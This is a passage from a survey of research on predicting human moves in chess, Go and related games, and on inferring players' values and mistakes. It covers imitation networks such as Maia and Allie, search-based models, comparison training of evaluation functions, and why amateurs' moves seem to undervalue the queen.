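In every row but the last, search adds at most about one percentage point. The programs were tested on different moves, and Jacob and colleagues also started with a much less accurate imitation network. A better network might have learned some of what their search supplied. Too much search reduces accuracy. When the program departed furthest from the imitation network's predictions, its accuracy for players rated 1100 fell from 51.1 to 47.4 per cent.

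The benefit grows with the players' strength, and *Matilda* extends the pattern to the top of the Lichess ratings. It gives engine evaluations of likely moves to a network that adjusts the predictions of Maia-3. To measure what the evaluations add, *Matilda* compares two versions trained on the same games. The evaluations improved a score based on the probability the model gave to the human's move by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800–2900 and 9.6 per cent for those above 3000. In Go, the improvement was about 2 per cent for professionals, and there was none for strong amateurs. The chess results are weak evidence about ordinary players, because most positions below 2800 had no engine evaluations.

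The largest gains came where Maia-3 predicted a move that fails tactically and the human avoided it. The evaluations therefore mainly helped predict good moves by people who had calculated well. This is useful evidence that strong players search, but not evidence about how their mistakes arise.

Without help from imitation, a search model can predict moves much less accurately than a neural network. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) compared van Opheusden's model with a network trained only to predict moves, using nearly 11 million games of four-in-a-row from the mobile app. The network predicted 41.7 per cent of moves correctly, while the search model, with one set of parameters for all players, predicted 34.9 per cent. In positions where the two disagreed, Kuperwajs and colleagues found that the search model sometimes discarded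 a necessary defensive move before searching it, which people rarely did. Correcting this closed about a tenth of the gap between the models' log-likelihoods per move. People also tended to open in the corners, for no strategic reason.

Search thus explains little about ordinary players' moves beyond what a good imitation model already predicts. People may still search a lot, because a network trained on human moves learns what they choose after thinking, and so includes the results of their search without representing the search itself. But imitation misses something. The network that imitates players rated 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below their level. With search added, it easily beats its original version and predicts human moves more accurately.

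### Limited search and the inferred goal

The search account is useful for inferring preferences mainly because it makes a prediction that a different goal does not. Suppose a player keeps declining sacrifices that win material eight half-moves later. She may dislike sacrifices, or she may not look that far ahead. If she plays sacrifices that pay off after two half-moves, limited search is the better explanation. This inference works only if her search depth is fairly stable and the observer knows how she quickly estimates the positions where her search stops. The evidence above gives reasons to doubt both conditions.

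In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred goals and planning depth together from human behaviour in traffic simulations rather than a board game. Participants crossed a road on foot or overtook cars on a motorway. The model combines several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, and the weight given to each planner depends on the situation. Its accuracy in predicting actions was 65 per cent for the pedestrians and 72 per cent for the drivers, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method based on planning over the whole task.

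The inferred goals changed much less. The two methods' reward functions had a correlation of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, close to the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. That could mean the goal is fairly easy to recover even with the wrong planning depth, or that both methods share some other mistake. Plain imitation, which infers no goal, still predicted the actions best, with 69 per cent correct for the pedestrians and 79 per cent for the drivers.

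## Predicting the moves of players at a given strength

Networks that imitate human players learn from examples which moves people play in which positions, including mistakes, without any theory of why people err. They are the closest thing in chess to the complete table of behaviour that Christiano imagined, so they show how much such a table would help someone trying to infer a goal.

During training, the network receives a position and gives each legal move a probability. The training program adjusts the network to reduce a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the move the human played. Suppose that in positions of a certain kind, 30 per cent of players at some rating leave a knight where the opponent can take it. If the network gives this mistake a probability of q and divides the rest correctly among the other moves, its average penalty is −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q),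 plus a constant, which is smallest when q is 0.3. With enough games by players of that rating, the network learns to make the mistake as often as they do, provided it can recognise the kind of position.

### Why weakened engines imitate people poorly

Chess websites have long offered easier opponents by limiting how far an engine searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether this also makes the engine's moves more like a human's. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program's top choice is the move the human played. Their test used nine sets of Lichess games, one for each hundred-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. They left out each side's first five moves and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. The table shows where each program predicted best.

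| Program | Best accuracy | Rating band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela Chess Zero, early version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela Chess Zero, late version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

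Stockfish predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves at every search depth, including the depths at which it plays badly. The Stockfish version that best predicted the moves of 1100-rated players was one of the strongest, although it plays far better chess than they do.

A strong engine often chooses the same moves as people, probably because most human moves are sensible. A weakened engine matches them less often because it adds its own mistakes, which come in different places from human ones. An engine that searches five half-moves ahead rarely misses a capture within that range but cannot detect anything beyond it. A beginner may overlook a capture on the very next move and still follow a sound long-term plan.

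Leela learns by playing against itself, and its developers keep copies from every stage of training. The early copies are weak, but they predicted weak players' moves even worse than Stockfish did. One version of medium strength matched 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

### Training on human games

Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg released in 2020, uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns from human games. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band, on 12 million games apiece. Each version is most accurate at predicting the moves of players close to its own rating, often one band higher, and its accuracy falls steadily further away. The lowest accuracy was 46 per cent, when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of players rated 1100.

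Maia plays without search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Later researchers got slight gains from search by tuning how closely the search kept to human habits.

Much of what Maia learned does not depend on rating. The versions for players rated 1100 and 1900 made the same top prediction in 65 per cent of positions. Weak and good club players therefore differ in a minority of their moves, and a model's average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it predicts those moves.

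McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. On 18 million moves, half of them blunders, the network was right 67.7 per cent of the time when given only the position, and 71.7 per cent when also given the players' ratings, their remaining time and an engine's evaluation. It predicted blunders far better than they could using Maia's move predictions. So a model can be good at picking the most likely move and still be poor at estimating the chance of a blunder.

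### The current models on a common test

Maia's nine versions were trained separately, so their predictions for the same position can vary erratically from one rating to the next. Maia-2, from 2024, is a single network for all players. It has eleven rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and for each it learns a list of numbers that changes which features of the position the later layers attend to. Users can set one category for the player and another for the opponent.

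Maia-3 replaces the categories with a continuous scale. According to *Chessformer*, the model learns one list of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, then mixes them according to the player's rating, so a player rated 1500 gets 70 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second. Allie, the program that searches longer where people would think longer, uses a similar mixture.

Accuracies from different test sets aren't comparable, because the players, time limits and choice of positions all affect how predictable the moves are. But *Chessformer* gives results for several models on the same 884,049 positions, which Allie's developers took from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. As in Maia's test, they removed early moves and moves made under time pressure.

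| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 is a general language model that OpenAI did not design for chess, but it predicted moves better than Maia-2 when given each game so far in ordinary chess notation. This may be partly because it had the earlier moves, while Maia-2 gets only the current position. Maia-3 also uses earlier positions. Adding the previous seven improved its predictions substantially, but going back further didn't help. Size seems to matter less, since a version of Maia-3 with a seventieth of Allie's parameters reached 55.4 per cent accuracy.

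In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) measured how much the game's history and the clock help to predict moves. Otter is a small network for rapid games, in which players typically have ten minutes each. Its test set contains 1.1 million positions from February 2025, divided equally among eleven rating bands. With only the position and the ratings, the network predicted 47.6 per cent of moves correctly. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9 per cent, and the time limit and the clock raised it to 55.2 per cent. The five moves the full model rated most likely included the human's choice 91 per cent of the time.

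*Otter* also reports beating Maia-2, but it relies on Maia-2's published accuracy on other positions, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better. The gains from history and the clock are more informative because all three versions were tested on the same positions. These gains are a problem for any error model that uses only the values of the available moves, since people with the same choices behave differently depending on how they reached the position and how much time they have left. Anderson and colleagues had already found that the blunder rate in a given endgame position changed with the opponent's previous move.

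### Similar accuracy, different strength

Allie's developers treated a chess game as a language model treats a sentence, with moves in place of words. They trained Allie on 91 million blitz games to predict moves, thinking times and resignations. According to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. Allie resigned in 86 per cent of the positions where the human had resigned, and in only 0.1 per cent of the others.

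The developers then had several versions of Allie play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. A version that imitates well at every level should perform at its opponent's rating. The version without search picked each move at random according to the probabilities it predicted for a player of the opponent's rating. Its performance differed from its opponents' ratings by 127 points on average, and against opponents rated about 2500 it performed like a player rated 2136. The version that searched longer on difficult moves differed by 49 points on average and performed at 2528 against the same group.

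Yet these two versions predict moves almost equally well, with accuracies of 55.7 and 55.9 per cent. A player who blunders on a few more moves in every hundred will lose many more games, but those moves barely affect the average accuracy. Predicting moves and measuring skill are therefore different abilities, even in a network that does both.

The gap in strength also matters for preference inference. The developers observed that the versions without search blundered pieces in ways that strong players don't. An observer who used such a network to judge a grandmaster's terrible move would probably overestimate how often grandmasters make such mistakes, and so be too quick to call the move an honest mistake.

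At the highest ratings, even the game records are unreliable. *Matilda* reports that in unfiltered samples above 3000, 76 to 98 per cent of the decisions came from declared engine accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. A network trained on those games would mostly imitate computers. With these accounts removed, Maia-3 predicted 60.1 per cent of blitz moves by players rated above 3000, and adding engine evaluations raised this to 66.1 per cent.

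### Why no model can reach 100 per cent

People do not always play the same move in the same position. If a player would choose three moves 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, the best possible prediction is right 60 per cent of the time. Even a perfect model of the player would therefore only be as accurate as the average probability of the most likely move. Nobody knows that average, because few positions after the opening occur often enough to measure it. The maximum possible accuracy also rises when the model has more information, such as the clock or the player's identity, because some choices that looked random become predictable. So it's hard to tell how far accuracy could rise above 57 per cent.

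For testing error models, the probabilities matter more than the top choice. A common measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average −ln p penalty. A perplexity of 4 means the model did as well as if it had narrowed each choice to four equally likely moves. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, compared Maia and Maia-2 on 225,280 blitz positions. The accuracies were nearly identical, at 51.3 and 51.5 per cent, but perplexity fell from 5.45 with Maia to 4.53 with Maia-2. The typical probability given to the human's move therefore rose from about 18 to 22 per cent.

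Counting top predictions can also mislead about blunders. Tarun Kumar S writes that Otter systematically underpredicts them, and attributes this to training that favours the most common move. But the −ln p penalty also rewards correct probabilities for rare moves. If 20 per cent of players blunder in some position, a perfect model would give the blunder a probability of 20 per cent, yet the blunder would never be its top prediction. Counting top predictions therefore cannot show whether Otter's probabilities for blunders are too low.

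In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) object to accuracy for a similar reason: it penalises natural variation. They adapted Maia-2 to each of 16 leading players of the past, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. As an alternative to accuracy, they sort all of a player's moves into the cells of a grid by the kind of change each move makes to the board, then compare the totals with the model's. Adding search lowered the average accuracy from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent but brought the totals closer to the player's.

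Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that search made the model's style more faithful, though they allow that it may only have smoothed the totals. The second explanation seems quite likely, because their measure ignores which move the model played in which position. A model could match the overall mixture of moves while getting almost every individual move wrong, a weakness Regan illustrated with his box of stopped watches.

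### Mistakes that identify the player

Models of individual chess players predict moves better than models based on rating alone. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) retrained Maia on one person's games at a time, which raised its accuracy by more than 4 percentage points on average. The gain required at least 5,000 games per person, and fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have that many.

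Tang and colleagues developed Maia4All, which needs about 20 games from a player. They first trained Maia-2 further on players with long records, giving each player a separate list of numbers in place of a rating category. For a newcomer, another network finds the established players whose moves are most similar. The program starts from a weighted average of their lists and adjusts it to fit the newcomer's games. On the 225,280 positions, from 110 players the model had not trained on, using 20 games from each player raised accuracy from 51.5 to 53.2 per cent.

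Given 100 games by one of 400 players, the individual models of McIlroy-Young and colleagues could also identify the player 98 per cent of the time. They could identify players from their mistakes alone. If mistakes were independent random noise around the values of the moves, as the Boltzmann model assumes, players of the same strength would be hard to tell apart by their mistakes, so these must follow personal patterns. The patterns seem to be strongest among weaker players. In *Matilda*, knowing the player's identity improved predictions about five times as much for ratings of 1000–1250 as for 2250–2500.

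However, a personal model does not distinguish a player's preferences from their weaknesses. A player who avoids exchanging queens may enjoy complicated positions or may overestimate the danger in simple ones. The model learns how often the player avoids the exchange, but either explanation could produce the same frequency.

### Imitating Go players by rank and year

KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a comparable model for Go, released in July 2024. It learned from many human games to predict moves by players of all ranks and from different periods. According to the release announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can choose to imitate players of a particular rank or professionals from a particular year, going back to 1800.

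Professional play changed after AlphaGo, and an observer could mistake that change for a change of goal. The year setting could prevent this mistake, because a network trained on games from both periods can show which moves were normal in each.

*Matilda* used this network as its starting point for Go. Adding search results slightly improved predictions of professionals' moves, by 1.8 per cent for games from 2014–15 and 2.2 per cent for games from 2025, a difference well within the margin of error. *Matilda* takes this as a sign that search captures the professionals' own calculation, since players in 2014 had no superhuman program whose moves they could memorise. That is reasonable, but the professional models trained on only about 40,000 decisions, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference between the periods.

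### What Maia-2 represents when it imitates a beginner

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked inside Maia-2 to find out how the network imitates a beginner's blunders. At a low rating setting, it might no longer detect that a piece is under attack, or it might detect the attack but give it little weight in choosing a move.

The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's top choice is a blunder at the lowest rating setting but the best move from some higher setting upward. They also defined 172 concepts that a program can check on any board, such as threats to particular pieces and king safety. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the concept is present. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time at every rating setting, and a probe trained at one setting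 also worked well at the others.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal activity into move probabilities and holds 8 per cent of the network's parameters. They made a separate version for each of 71 concepts and trained it to choose the best move. On new positions involving the same concept, the share of best moves at settings below 1200 rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. A layer trained only on activity at the highest setting still reached 80 per cent at the low ones. But a layer trained for one concept generally did worse than the original network on positions involving other concepts, so the training had not made the network a better player overall.

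They also left the layers unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. This raised the share of best moves at the low settings to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when they amplified random features.

The network therefore had the information needed for a better move at the low settings, and the rating mostly changed how it used that information. Part of this follows from Maia-2's design, in which the first layers process the board without receiving the rating and the same parameters serve beginners and experts. The concepts are also limited to what is visible on the current board. Jiao and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms, and a skill such as planning several moves ahead might work differently.

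These findings don't show that human beginners detect the threats they fail to answer. But the study gives an example of how missing a threat and disregarding it would produce the same moves. Researchers had to examine and alter the network's internal workings to tell which it was doing. With a human player, they would need other evidence, such as what the player says a move will lead to.

### What records of one goal leave out

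These models learn almost entirely from people who were trying to win, so they estimate P(a | s, R₀), the probability of a move given the position and R₀, the goal the players actually had. To decide between R₀ and another goal R, an observer also needs P(a | s, R), the probability that the same person would play the move if their goal were R. Ordinary games do not provide this second probability, however many there are. In Ding's case, a good predictor could help estimate how often a player who wants a draw would offer the rooks, but not how often a player who wants to lose would.

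If we don't assume the players' goal, the same predictions fit very different accounts of it. The players who leave a knight to be captured 30 per cent of the time might, for example, move it to safety 40 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with β at 10 would calculate that losing the knight lowers their expected score by only ln(40/30)/10, or about 0.03. If the loss really lowers it by 0.3, the observer would conclude that they hardly care about the knight. Another observer, who assumes that they want to win, would conclude that they often overlook the capture. Both accounts reproduce the network's probabilities for these two moves exactly, so a better network would not help us choose between them.

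The rating setting can help find some mistakes. If a move becomes rare as the setting rises, it was probably a mistake, and if it stays common, it may reflect what people want. But this assumes players of all ratings have the same goal. It would also miss mistakes that everyone makes and give the wrong answer in the endgames where stronger players blunder more often.

Some records contain games played with other goals, but researchers usually discard them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left out the fastest games partly because players sometimes make mistakes on purpose to avoid running out of time. Those players accept worse moves to save time, and an error model should be able to handle that kind of change in goal. Lichess also hosts antichess, in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. Researchers could fit an error model to people's ordinary games and test whether it predicts the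 same people's antichess moves. The test would be demanding because captures are compulsory in antichess and people have much less practice at it.

Even with a single goal, an accurate policy is the best available benchmark for an error model. Combined with the goal of winning, an error model gives a probability for every move, which researchers can compare with what people play. Game records alone allow this comparison only in common positions, because most middlegame positions occur once. A network pools evidence from similar positions, so it can estimate the probabilities in any position. Kuperwajs and colleagues used a network this way for four-in-a-row and found that their search model was discarding defensive moves that people rarely miss. The network's accuracy also sets a target for the error model. If the network correctly predicts 57 per cent of moves and the error model predicts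 45 per cent in the same set, the error model misses at least 12 percentage points of predictable behaviour.

This kind of test can rule out an error model, but a model that passes may still fail when the player has a different goal. Suppose one model explains a player's moves by limited search and another by habit, and both match the network equally well on games played to win. Those games can't show which model is right. If the player needed only a draw, the search model would predict safer moves, while the habit model would predict the same moves as before.

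## Recovering what players value from the moves they choose

Researchers were working out what players value from game records long before inverse reinforcement learning had a name. They wanted stronger programs, not a theory of preferences. Game programs use an *evaluation function* to score the positions where their search stops. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

V = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

Each f is a feature of the position, such as the player's number of rooks minus the opponent's, and each weight w sets how much the feature counts. A programmer can guess the weights or try to deduce them from good players' moves, by assuming that the player preferred the result of each move to the result of every alternative. If a player gives up a bishop for a knight when nothing else is at stake, the knight's weight must be larger than the bishop's. Giving up a queen for a rook and a bishop implies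 that w_Q < w_R + w_B. Thousands of moves give a long list of such inequalities, and a computer looks for the weights that satisfy as many as possible.

### From checkers to shogi

Arthur Samuel used this idea in a checkers program he described in 1967. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, he counted how often each feature gave some alternative a higher score than the expert's move. Chess programmers adopted the approach in the 1980s.

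Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, applied it to backgammon and gave it the name *comparison training*. His earlier network had learned from numerical scores for individual moves. But scoring every bad move takes an expert a very long time, and Tesauro thought that experts in many fields don't think in absolute scores anyway. It is easier to record which option they choose. His new network takes two positions, a and b, and has two identical halves, each of which reduces one position to a single number. The output depends on the difference between the numbers, so the network can never prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. With the usual S-shaped output, the formula is

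P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V(a) − V(b)))),

which is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options.

Tesauro trained the network on 400 games in which he had played both sides. In the largest and hardest category of positions, it matched his choice 65 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the earlier network. It used about 300 weights instead of 8,000, and won about 42 per cent of its games against him.

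In chess, comparing positions immediately after a move can be badly misleading. A queen that captures a defended pawn seems to have won a pawn until the opponent takes the queen. The developers of Deep Thought, a chess machine of the late 1980s, therefore compared the positions that a search reached a few moves later. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, made this work on a much larger scale in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Their program looks one move ahead, plays out any captures and gives each legal move a score s. For the human's move d and each alternative m, it then calculates a penalty of

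1 / (1 + e^(a × (s(d) − s(m)))),

where a sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 if the human's move scores much better than the alternative and close to 1 if it scores much worse. The total is roughly the number of alternatives that the program ranks above the moves people played. The program adjusts its weights to reduce this total, searches again with the new weights and repeats the process.

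Hoki and Kaneko fitted about forty million weights to more than 47,000 games, most of them by professionals. The fitted weights predicted the human's move in 37 per cent of new positions. The method clearly works for building a strong program, since it helped theirs, Bonanza, win the 2013 World Computer Shogi Championship.

It is less clear that the weights show what the players valued. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the program's choices unchanged, the same ambiguity as between β and the values in the Boltzmann model. Hoki and Kaneko dealt with this by fixing the total of the thirteen piece values at 6,500. When they ran an older form of comparison training without such a limit, the piece values kept growing after their ratios had stopped changing. When they started their own method from 444 random sets of piece values, it settled on many different but broadly similar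 answers.

### What amateurs' moves imply about the pieces

Strong players' moves are a fairly safe guide to good weights because most of them are good. Paulsen and Fürnkranz applied the method to weak players in *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths* (2010), hoping that a program with a beginner's weights would play like a beginner.

They collected games in which White was rated about 1000, 1200, 1400 or 1600, with 3,000 games in the lowest group and about 10,500 in each of the top two. From each game they took one position every five moves. Each position had about 29 alternatives to the move played, and comparing the played move with each alternative gave 2.35 million comparisons for the 1600 group alone. For each comparison, a simple chess program searched ahead from both moves and described the two resulting positions with 332 features.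 Five were the values of the pieces other than the king, seven were positional features such as doubled pawns (two pawns of the same colour on one file), and the other 320 described where the pieces stood. They then used a ranking support vector machine, a standard method for learning an order from pairwise comparisons, to look for weights that ranked the position resulting from the played move above the other.

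Much of what it learned was sensible. In all four groups, it rated passed pawns as good, doubled pawns and knights at the edge of the board as bad, and a central king as better in endgames than in openings. But the piece values were odd. Counting a pawn as 1, a bishop was worth about 2.5, a rook about 3.3 and a queen slightly more than 5, whereas most beginners learn values of 3, 5 and 9. Knights were worth about a tenth of a pawn more than bishops in every group, although strong players usually prefer bishops. The penalty for doubled pawns was much larger than the one the program's developer had set by hand. Paulsen and Fürnkranz note that weaker players are known for worrying too much about doubled pawns.

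The learned programs differed much less in strength than the players did. When the programs searched two half-moves ahead, the one trained on 1600-rated players scored 63.5 out of 100 against the one trained on 1000-rated players. Real players 600 points apart would be expected to score about 97 to 3. At four half-moves, the score was only 53 to 47. On an internet chess server, the 1600 program's rating was on average 38 points above the 1000 program's. Search depth made a far bigger difference. With its weights unchanged, the 1000 program had a blitz rating of 1088 when it looked one half-move ahead and 1839 when it could search as deeply as time allowed.

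Hoki and Kaneko found something similar in shogi. They trained programs on the games of five groups of amateurs and played each program against one trained on professionals' games. The program trained on the weakest amateurs won 33 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the strongest won 42 per cent. That is a gap of less than 70 Elo points, although the two groups of players were at least 770 points apart on their website's rating scale. The gap might have been larger if the training hadn't started from weights already learned from professionals' games.

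Most of the difference between a weak player and a good one therefore seems to come from something other than the weights. The 1000-rated players probably knew fairly well what a good position looks like, and lost because they overlooked things. A method that explains every move by the player's values has to explain these oversights that way too, which is a problem.

### Why the queen came out so cheap

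The simplest explanation of the low queen value is that amateurs underrate the queen. They are unlikely to do so consciously, since the nine-point value is one of the first things many players learn, but a player can know the number and still trade a queen too readily.

Paulsen and Fürnkranz guess instead that five pawns might be about right for a queen's value when humans play out the game. Among strong players, an extra bishop is usually enough to win, but weak players may win a queen and then blunder the game away, so an extra queen would improve their chances by less. But the training used only the moves of the games, not their results, so this explanation works only if amateurs have learned from experience how much a queen helps players like themselves and choose their moves accordingly.

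The third possibility is that the low value comes from the method, which treats a move that loses the queen by accident as a preference for the position without it. To simplify, suppose a player has two moves that are equally good except that one leaves a piece where the opponent can take it without loss. If players leave a pawn to be taken 20 per cent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of saving it. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of saving a queen worth nine pawns should then be 4⁹ to 1, so players should leave it to be taken only about once in 262,000 such positions. If they actually do so once in a thousand, an observer who uses the model will conclude that they value a queen at about five pawns (4⁵ is 1,024), even if they know it is worth nine.

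The ranking method that Paulsen and Fürnkranz used differs from the Boltzmann model, but it also cannot allow for oversights. Methods of this type usually penalise the squares of the weights to avoid overfitting, which holds down the largest weights most, and in chess the largest piece weight should be the queen's.

Game results provide some evidence about how much a queen helps a player win. In *Determining Chess Piece Values Using Machine Learning*, Gupta, Gupta and Grattoni used about 554,000 Lichess games, mostly between players rated 1250 to 2250, to estimate how well each difference in pieces predicted the winner. Their estimates can be expressed in pawns and compared with the values that Paulsen and Fürnkranz inferred from moves.

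| Source of the values | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Queen, in knights or bishops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual teaching | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Amateurs' moves (Paulsen and Fürnkranz) | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 | just over 5 | just over 2 |
| Results, from the pieces halfway through the game (Gupta and colleagues) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Results, from the pieces at the end (Gupta and colleagues) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

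Measured in pawns, the results explain most of the gap between nine and five. The amateurs' value for a rook also looks about right. But the queen's value estimated from the moves is still lower than its value estimated from the results, especially relative to knights and bishops.

These results may also overstate the value of a pawn. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, points out that a stronger player is more likely both to be ahead in material and to win, so some of the material's apparent value reflects the player's skill. Pav corrected for the difference in rating between opponents, which Gupta and colleagues did not, and found piece values fairly close to the traditional ones in several years of Lichess games. If Pav's estimates are more accurate, the queen's low value in the amateurs' moves is mostly a mistake, either by the players or by the method.

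The result for knights is easier to judge. Pav and Gupta et al. both found that bishops were worth slightly more than knights, while the amateurs' moves implied the reverse. Players usually exchange a bishop for a knight on purpose, so oversight is a less convincing explanation, and the amateurs may well have misjudged the pieces. The comparison is still loose because the studies used different groups of players.

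### How to tell the explanations apart

The queen's value rose slightly between the 1400 and 1600 groups. Paulsen and Fürnkranz count this in favour of their guess, since stronger players are better at winning with an extra queen. But stronger players also leave their queens to be taken less often, so the rise fits the oversight explanation equally well. Other evidence could distinguish the explanations:

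| Explanation | Effect of an extra queen on results at the same rating | Value inferred from deliberate exchanges only | What players say when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players underrate the queen | Much more than five pawns | Stays low | Low, unless they repeat what they were taught |
| A queen helps weak players less | About five pawns | Stays low | Could be either |
| The method misreads oversights | Much more than five pawns | Rises | About nine pawns |

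For the first test, researchers could use a network like the one Narayanan and colleagues trained, which predicts the result of a game between people of a given rating. They would compare its predictions for many positions before and after a player trades a queen for other pieces.

In the second test, deleting every move that loses a queen would guarantee a higher estimated value for the queen, whatever the players believed. It would be better to select positions where the player could start an obvious exchange, such as a queen for a rook and a bishop, and to keep those positions whether or not the player started it.

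Researchers could also simulate players who value a queen at nine pawns but sometimes fail to notice an attack, then apply the ranking method to their games. If the method estimated the queen's value at about five pawns, oversights would be enough to explain the result. The explanations could all be partly true, and the simulation would help show how much of the gap each accounts for.

### Asking experts instead of watching them

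Expert annotations offer one way to avoid mistaking blunders for preferences, because an annotator can mark even a champion's bad move as a blunder. Chess experts often publish games with standard symbols that rate moves from "??" (very poor) to "!!" (very good). Other symbols show which side is better and by roughly how much. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014), in *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, used these judgments to learn an evaluation function. They note that inverse reinforcement learning assumes near-perfect demonstrations, which are rarely available.

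Researchers took 86,767 annotated games from a commercial database and turned the annotations into comparisons. If an annotator thought White had a decisive advantage in one position and a slight advantage in another, the first counted as better for White. They compared positions only within a game, because different annotators might use terms like "moderate" and "decisive" differently. This produced about 5 million comparisons between positions and 190,000 between moves. They used the comparisons to set the weights of 16 features in Cuckoo, a strong open-source engine, and tested the resulting programs in tournaments.

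The judgments about positions produced much stronger programs than the judgments about moves, and combining the two did not improve them further. But every learned program was weaker than the original engine with its hand-tuned weights, and more data hardly helped. The learned weights again undervalued material.

Wirth and Fürnkranz suspected that annotators comment only on interesting positions. Annotators rarely write, for example, that a player who is a queen down is losing. To test this, the two researchers took positions that annotators had called decisive, removed another piece from the losing side and added a comparison in which the new position was worse for that side. The programs trained with these artificial examples did better than all the other learned programs, but not as well as the original program.

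Both moves and stated judgments can lead us to underestimate how much players value material. Players sometimes give pieces away by mistake. Stated judgments avoid that source of error, but annotators leave out what they consider obvious.

This comparison of words with moves is rough because the annotators were mostly strong players, while the moves in the earlier study came from amateurs, and the two studies used different engines and features. A better test would compare amateurs' moves with their own comments. Some suitable records may already exist, since *Picking the Amateur's Mind* (Scheible and Schütze, 2014) used the language of game annotations to predict how strong a player was.

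### Wanting to win and wanting a queen

We could not learn what a player ultimately wants even from a perfect set of weights. A *final goal* is something a person wants for its own sake, and anything that helps achieve a goal has *instrumental value*. In chess, winning is normally the final goal, and a queen has instrumental value because it helps a player win. Comparison training recovers instrumental values, mixed with the player's beliefs and oversights.

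Wanting material for its own sake and wanting it as a means to winning are easy to confuse because they usually lead to the same move. But when a player can force checkmate by giving up a queen, someone who wants to win will sacrifice it if they see the checkmate, while someone who wants material for its own sake will keep it. A player who keeps the queen may therefore value it too much or may have missed the combination. A program that adopted the weights inferred from players' moves as its final goal would put off checkmate in won positions to collect more pieces.

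Players with the same final goal can also have different weights. In *A Methodology for Learning Players' Styles from Game Records*, Levene and Fenner (2009) tried to learn the individual evaluation functions of two recent world champions and then use them to tell which champion had White. They report some encouraging results. Presumably both champions wanted to win but differed on how best to do it, which is why Levene and Fenner call the differences style.

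Changing the final goal can reverse the pieces' instrumental values. Pav applied the same analysis to antichess, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and found that the pieces had negative values. Weights learned from ordinary chess would predict an antichess player's moves less well than no weights at all. Someone who knew the player's final goal could work out new weights from the new rules. Pav took that goal from the rules rather than inferring it, because estimating a piece's value from results requires knowing who won.

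Recent chess research, including work by Jacob and colleagues and by Narayanan and colleagues, has mostly taken the final goal as given. Outside chess, *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018) goes further by using inverse reinforcement learning to study people's motivations in large, complex games, where players may want many things besides victory. Its method assumes that players act to maximise their total reward, so it has the same difficulty with mistakes as comparison training. The inferred motives are also hard to check, because no rule in these games defines what a player wants.

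A much simpler game allows a check on inferred rewards. In *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), two experts played a browser game in which they touched randomly appearing targets worth one point each. The researchers inferred reward functions from the experts' play and used one to improve other players' performance. If the experts were playing only for points, anything in the inferred rewards beyond one point per target would reflect their technique or an error in the inference. The researchers tend to regard such rewards as information about behaviour, which is enough for coaching because a learner mainly needs to know how the expert plays.

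## Poker: hidden cards, equilibrium and attitudes to risk

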